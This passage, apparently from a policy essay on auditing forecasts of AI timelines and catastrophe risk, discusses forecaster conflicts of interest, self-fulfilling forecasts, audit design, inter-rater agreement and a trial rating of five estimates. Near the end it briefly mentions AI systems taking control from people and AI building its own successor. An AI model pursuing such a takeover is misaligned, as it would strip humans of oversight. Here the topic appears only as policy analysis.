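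Safety organisations depend on donors who think the risk is serious, and some of these organisations advocate policies that seem more urgent if AGI is near. The AI Futures Project published proposals for regulating AI in August, the same month as its forecast, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

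Many of the estimates and much of the data also share a funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has awarded Epoch AI about $48 million since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. It also employed Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith when they wrote their best-known reports. These ties could give errors in the estimates and data a common source. But Open Philanthropy also paid superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument and let him publish the review, although their overall estimate was a fifth of his. Epoch AI also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests in AI and semiconductor stocks.

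Critics have something to lose too. LeCun worked for Meta when he put the risk below 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued publicly that AI is a "normal technology", so a sudden takeoff would damage their reputations. Saks has a professional interest in showing that AI forecasters need the methods of finance. J. Scott Armstrong took a public side in disputes over climate policy. While preparing for a Senate hearing, he asked government researchers for the data behind their polar bear forecasts. They refused because they were still using the data, which was not a good reason even though Armstrong had a stake in the dispute.

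The evidence on whether interests affect AI estimates is mixed. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly overoptimistic about progress, which fits their interests, but groups with less at stake underestimated progress by a larger margin. The tournament's experts gave higher risk estimates than its superforecasters and had closer ties to effective altruism, but they also knew more about the risks, and their views may have led to those ties. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so an employer's interests can't explain all the differences.

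A better test would follow the same people as they change jobs. If researchers' risk estimates consistently fell after they joined AI companies and rose after they left, that would be evidence that employment affects estimates, although people can also change jobs because their views have changed. In the meantime, a conflict of interest is a good reason to check a forecast more closely, but not to adjust it up or down.

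### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is *reflexive* if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. The standard example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry, which used it as the baseline for its 1994 technology roadmap. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The law's long success is therefore partly evidence of good coordination rather than good forecasting.

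Short AI timelines could be self-fulfilling. If investors buy more computing power because they expect AGI by 2030, AGI may arrive sooner. Warnings can have the opposite effect, and a warning that people heed will look wrong. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening if a government does nothing and a 4% chance if it acts, and the government will act only if the published forecast is at least 10%. No published forecast would then be accurate, because any forecast of 10% or more lowers the risk to 4% and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%.

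Scoring makes this worse. If the government acts and no catastrophe follows, a forecaster who published 20% gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 and a sceptic who published 1% gets 0.0001, even though the warning may have prevented the disaster. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when three of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their AI estimates partly because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

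The forecaster in the example could publish both probabilities, 20% without action and 4% with it. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these because a government can also use them to see what it would gain by acting. The drawback is that only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can ever score the forecast for the other.

Since its August update, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. The group had not previously settled whether to assume this, and some of its forecasters did so while its documentation implied the opposite. The assumption protects the forecast from being marked wrong because people responded to it by slowing AI down. But it also lets the forecasters blame a slowdown if AGI is late for some other reason, unless they say beforehand what would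 count as a slowdown and how many months of delay it could explain.

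## What a credible audit would need

Auditors can't make forecasters disclose more, but they can show which estimates outsiders are able to check. They also need to be checkable themselves. The raters in the 2007 climate audit had built their own instrument, rated a single chapter and counted every violation equally. Organisers of an audit of AI estimates could avoid these problems in eight steps:

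1. Choose the estimates by a published rule. The organisers could collect every numerical estimate that government documents and major newspapers quoted in the past year, sort them from lowest to highest, and draw the same number at random from the bottom, middle and top thirds. Without such a rule, someone who distrusts warnings could audit only Irving's 50%, and someone who distrusts reassurance could audit only LeCun's figure of below 0.01%.
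2. Fix the checklist and its weights, and post them with a date, before anyone rates an estimate. Otherwise the organisers could drop a principle after seeing that an estimate they liked had failed it.
3. Separate failure from lack of information. Auditors mark each principle as met, partly met, violated, not applicable or impossible to judge.
4. Appoint at least two auditors with opposed expectations, such as one who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely and one who thinks it very unlikely. Each writes down in advance which estimates they expect to do well, then rates them all alone.
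5. Send the draft ratings to the forecasters and let them answer. The climate panel could have pointed its auditors to the track record they had overlooked.
6. Publish everything, including each auditor's ratings from before they talked to each other, the forecasters' answers and any changes that followed.
7. Repeat the audit when an estimate changes. An audit of Carlsmith's original 5% says little about his later figure of more than 10%.
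8. Add an outcome check. The organisers could ask every forecaster for probabilities on the same 20 questions about AI, all due to resolve within two years, and report the scores separately from the audit.

The fourth step matters because expectations can affect even simple measurements. Armstrong cites a 1963 experiment in which researchers' hypotheses influenced the data they collected on rats. Auditors with opposing views won't exactly cancel out each other's biases, but readers can put more trust in the ratings the auditors agree on.

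The last step would allow a test of the audit itself. If forecasters who do well on the checklist are no more accurate than the others, the checklist or its weights are wrong. The test would take a while, because with 30 forecasters the correlation between checklist scores and accuracy would have to reach about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance.

### Scores and weights

When auditors can't judge an estimate on every item in a checklist, they should report its score as a range, to show how much depends on information they don't have. Suppose a checklist is worth ten points, and an estimate earns six, loses one and can't be judged on the other three. Counting those three as failures gives 60%, and ignoring them gives 86%, but the auditors should report a range from 60% to 90%. On this method, the 2007 audit would have found that the climate panel's chapter complied with between 13% and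 43% of the relevant principles.

A credible audit leaves principles that don't apply out of the total. The conditions in Armstrong's list help auditors decide which principles apply. For example, the principle of avoiding biased data sources applies only when other sources exist. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's own FrontierMath score before anyone else could test the model didn't violate this principle, although they should have said where the score came from.

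An audit would do better to weight each principle by whether the reason for it still holds for events without precedents than by how much it reduced error in experiments. Those experiments mostly concerned events with many precedents.

By that test, a clear question and disclosure should carry the most weight. Neither requires any precedent, and auditors can check little else without them. Combination needs no change either, but auditors should look at how similar the forecasters are. The other four standards need adapting:

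- Base rates: auditors can ask whether the forecaster considered several reference classes, including some that point the other way, and explained the weight given to each.
- Decomposition: the forecaster should estimate the whole directly as well as step by step. A large gap between the two answers is a sign that something is wrong with one of them.
- Tested extrapolation: auditors can ask for tests on quantities that a model projects along the way to AGI, such as time horizons.
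- Calibration: a record on AI milestones should count for more in an audit of timelines than in an audit of risk estimates.

One simple scheme gives three points each for a clear question and for disclosure, and one point for each of the other five standards. Other people could reasonably choose different weights, so the auditors should also publish the scores with equal weights.

### Measuring agreement between auditors

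Two auditors who agree on 80% of their ratings may seem reliable. But if both of them mark most principles as violated, they will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two auditors rate the same 40 items as follows:

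| | Second auditor: violated | Second auditor: met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor: violated | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| First auditor: met | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

The two auditors agree on 32 of the 40 items, or 80%. The first marks 75% of the items as violated and the second marks 70%. If their ratings were independent, both would mark 52.5% of the items as violated (0.75 × 0.70) and 7.5% as met (0.25 × 0.30), for an expected agreement of 60%. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. This estimate is rough because there are so few items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

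Medical researchers often report kappa when they check one another's work. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of whether scientists stick to the plans they register, reports a kappa of 0.67 between two people who independently decided which of 464 papers were relevant. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, three reviewers compared trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals with their registrations and reached 0.87. Auditors of AI estimates would probably agree less, because deciding whether a forecaster took base rates seriously takes more judgment than checking whether two documents name the same outcome.

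Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If two auditors each mark 38 of 40 items as violated but share no exceptions, they agree on 90% of the items. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly negative. An audit should therefore report the raw agreement as well.

When kappa is low, the pattern of disagreement is more useful than kappa itself. If the auditors disagree mostly about one principle, its wording is probably too vague. If the auditor who fears a catastrophe consistently rates high estimates more favorably than the other auditor does, expectations are influencing the ratings. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the ratings are correct, since two auditors can make the same mistake.

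### What other kinds of review could contribute

Banks, climate scientists and medical researchers have each developed a form of review that covers part of what an AI audit would need.

US banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators examine a model's design, assumptions and data (conceptual soundness), compare its output with what happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking whether it still works as conditions change (monitoring). Banks normally validate a model before they first use it.

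The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed. Critics of AI forecasts lack that standing. The critic titotal found errors in the *AI 2027* model, but the forecasters were free to ignore them. A government department could give critics some of that standing by declining to rely on a timeline model until outsiders had validated it.

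An audit could easily copy two other features of the guidance. Validators spend the most effort on the models that matter most to the bank's decisions. They also look for assumptions and data that several models share, since one mistake could affect them all. An auditor who rated Davidson's takeoff model and Cotra's biological anchors separately might miss that Davidson took a crucial input from Cotra.

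The comparison has limits. Regulators can't enforce the guidance, and they won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it. Banks can also check their models against thousands of loans, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to check risk estimates against. And the guidance doesn't count simple arithmetic as a model, so it probably wouldn't cover Carlsmith's multiplication of six probabilities, though it would cover something like the AI Futures Model.

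Climate assessments show how critics and authors can answer each other in public. According to the IPCC (2024), experts comment on the first draft of a report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors reply in writing to every comment, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and replies alongside the final report. Its sixth assessment drew 206,478 comments. Many exchanges are mundane. On one draft, a reviewer asked what had happened to a missing section. The authors replied that it was out of scope and that they had passed the relevant material to another group, but couldn't say whether that group had used it. Even so, an outsider can see that someone raised the question and how the authors handled it.

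*Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by a lead author of the sixth assessment, reports that almost anyone who claims expertise can take part in the review, and that reviewers with no scientific affiliation occasionally found significant errors. But the number of comments overwhelmed the authors, and comments from well-known scientists may have received more attention. Reviewers also rarely try to reproduce a result, so the process is not an audit.

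The chapter also warns that authors may dismiss comments that challenge a report's framing. Many reviewers of a 2018 report were uneasy that it treated one method of removing carbon dioxide, burning plants for energy and burying the emissions, as viable on a very large scale, but the framing did not change. Dismissing such comments would seriously weaken an AI audit, where the most important objections are often about framing, such as whether an AI catastrophe has any reference class. Auditors with opposed expectations would help, because at least one of them would probably take such an objection seriously.

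Medical trials show why the checklist should be fixed beforehand. A drug trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and researchers who choose the main one after seeing the results can usually find something that improved. Preregistration prevents this by having them publicly name the main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. It found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 57% of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been preregistered, and in 8% of the 25 published later, all of which had been.

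Preregistration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed around 2000. For instance, there may have been fewer effective new drugs to test. But the later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to use a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't seem to be the reason. And 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they hadn't committed to one in advance. An auditor who could choose among 139 principles would have at least as much freedom to decide which results to emphasize.

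Registering a plan doesn't guarantee that people follow it. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* pooled 70 papers covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a main outcome that differed from the registered one. Many of the papers didn't record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so some may have done so. The review also mentions a trial in which journals sending peer reviewers the registered plans made no measurable difference. An audit's organisers should therefore assign one person to compare the finished audit with the plan.

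None of these systems would be enough alone. An AI audit could borrow independent validation from banks, public replies from climate science and a registered plan from medicine, but it would still need someone to run and fund it.

Sarma and colleagues called for something similar in their 2026 review for RAND. They note that a single team or individual usually builds each influential AI forecasting model, and that outsiders haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. They want several kinds of institution to do this work, including universities, civil society groups, governments and international partnerships, so that it would continue if one of them lost interest or independence. They also say forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

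Sarma and colleagues suggest US science and defence agencies and private philanthropy, among others, as funders for forecasting research. Philanthropic money would need some care, because Coefficient Giving already supports much of the field and an auditor that depended on it would be checking its funder's other projects. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that if the shortest credible timelines are right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. That is a reason to start with a small audit of a few influential estimates instead of waiting for a permanent institution.

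### A trial reading of five estimates

The following table applies the seven standards to five estimates. It is a trial reading rather than a finished audit because nobody registered the plan in advance, there was no second auditor, and the forecasters haven't had a chance to reply. "Partly met" counts for half the points, and "tested extrapolation" applies only to models that project a trend.

| Standard | AI researcher survey (5%) | Persuasion tournament (0.38% and 3%) | Carlsmith's argument (original 5%) | AI Futures Model (timelines) | Irving's statement (about 50%) |
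|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question | Partly met: several wordings, but no deadline | Met: a deadline and a threshold for extinction | Partly met: a deadline, but vague premises | Partly met: assumes no slowdown, which leaves room for dispute | Violated: no deadline |
| Base rates | Can't be judged | Partly met: teams mentioned them, often without figures | Violated: works only from the steps | Not applicable: starts from trends | Can't be judged |
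| Decomposition | Can't be judged | Can't be judged | Met: six conditional steps | Met: models stages of automation separately | Can't be judged |
| Tested extrapolation | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Can't be judged: the old model fitted past data poorly, and the new one needs its own test | Not applicable |
| Combination | Partly met: many separate answers, but most people contacted may not have replied | Met: people forecast alone first, and each group has its own median | Violated: one person's numbers | Partly met: several forecasters, who work together | Violated: one person's number |
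| Calibration | Partly met: a mixed record on milestones | Partly met: a public record, but poor on AI | Can't be judged | Partly met: a public record, with progress slower than predicted | Can't be judged |
| Disclosure | Partly met: questions and answers, but no reasons | Met: questions, medians, rationales and scores | Partly met: reasons, but not the evidence behind the first step | Partly met: open code, but some private data | Violated |
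| Score, weighted | 40–60% | 80–90% | 40–50% | 50–60% | 0–30% |
| Score, equal weights | 33–67% | 67–83% | 33–50% | 50–67% | 0–50% |

The tournament scores highest with either set of weights, but its two groups produced their estimates through the same process. An audit can therefore show a minister only that both groups answered a clear question and recorded their reasoning, not which estimate to believe.

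Irving's score is low mostly because there is little to examine. Irving could raise it considerably in an afternoon by adding a deadline and writing down the reasons for the number and any past cases it rests on. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% would score between 15% and 45%, which is lower at the bottom end than the score for his original estimate of 5%, because he published no new reasons or probabilities with it. It may still be the better estimate, since he had another year to think and AI had advanced.

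Several ratings are open to argument. An auditor could say that the AI Futures Project should have used base rates, because Davidson had already shown how to apply them to timelines. Changing that rating from "not applicable" to "violated" would lower the model's weighted score to between 45% and 55%. Another auditor might mark down the tournament on combination because so many of its experts had ties to effective altruism. A second auditor and the forecasters' replies would bring out disagreements like these.

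A model could also get a high total score, with full marks on six standards, and still be useless because of one badly chosen assumption. Anyone using an audit should therefore read the ratings and the reasons for them before the total.

### What an audit result would justify

A government still has to decide how to use an estimate that does well in an audit. Armstrong recommends that decision-makers agree on how they would respond to each possible forecast before they see the actual one. He cites a study in which hospital administrators who hadn't done this ignored bed-demand forecasts they disliked. Officials could make the same kind of agreement about audits. For example, a ministry could decide in advance to use an estimate in its cost calculations only if the estimate answers a clear question and has published reasoning, and to treat any other estimate only as a reason for further research.

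Narayanan and Kapoor would probably consider even that too generous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they praise the tournament's transparency but still don't think governments should act on its numbers, because a published rationale doesn't supply the past cases or theory they ask for. They are harsher about surveys that simply report researchers' combined answers, and want policymakers to ignore those surveys. They do think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects have a role in policy.

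Narayanan and Kapoor also think numerical estimates are less informative than they seem. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for people with estimates about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Because a catastrophe could kill billions of people, even a 1% estimate can seem to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

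Molly Hickman replied that dropping the numbers makes communication worse. An exercise with 23 NATO officers showed that people understand words such as "unlikely" very differently. Hickman cared less about the exact spread of P(doom) estimates than about using forecasts to identify warning signs and decide how much risk is acceptable. She also asked what range Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind when they recommended policies that suit a range of estimates.

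Her last question shows where the two sides could make progress, because many decisions don't require an exact probability. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion and is considering a measure that would cut the risk by a tenth. If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worth buying when the risk is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both higher than that, so the government needn't choose between them. If the measure costs $2 trillion, the threshold is 2%, and the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, so it matters much more which is better.

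This calculation doesn't remove the objection about justification. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% would reject both measures, and the $1,000 trillion is as open to dispute as any P(doom). But a government can use the calculation to see which disagreements it has to settle. The calculation also gives a reason to demand stronger evidence for expensive or coercive measures than for cheap ones, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. A reader of their essay added that policies chosen to suit a range of estimates should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

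Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts mainly to construct scenarios. RAND's review recommends treating AGI the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. They prepare without first agreeing on how likely the war is, because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and takes a long time to prepare for. For AGI, governments would write plans for several possible futures, including ones where it arrives soon, and name in advance the developments that would make them reconsider. The review's examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

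This approach makes a government less dependent on any single estimate, but it still needs probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for and how to divide a budget among them. The triggers need the same scrutiny as forecasts. People already disagree about how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, with measurements ranging from almost nothing to a factor of four, so they would surely disagree about when AI had automated half of all AI research. An auditor could point out that problem before a government built a plan around the trigger.

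In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and set out the views behind it. They place responses to AI on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that could slow its effects. People who take only the first seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks, a view the essay attributes to many heads of AI companies. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They want to reform institutions and build a broad set of defences that includes aligning AI systems but centres on society's resilience.

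Much of that programme makes sense whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.38% or 3%. Hospitals and power companies that can withstand AI-enabled attacks are worth having even if AI never threatens humanity's survival. Resilience could limit the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered virus, but it would do much less if AI systems had already taken control and people had no way to take it back. How much to spend on resilience and how much on preventing a takeover still depends partly on how likely each danger is.

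Kapoor and colleagues also say that adapting to advanced AI will require evidence about how fast it spreads through the economy and whether it will begin to improve itself. People can forecast both a few years ahead and then check the forecasts against what happened. Jack Clark, for example, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. An auditor could ask Clark now what would count as building a successor unaided, and anyone could score the forecast in 2029.
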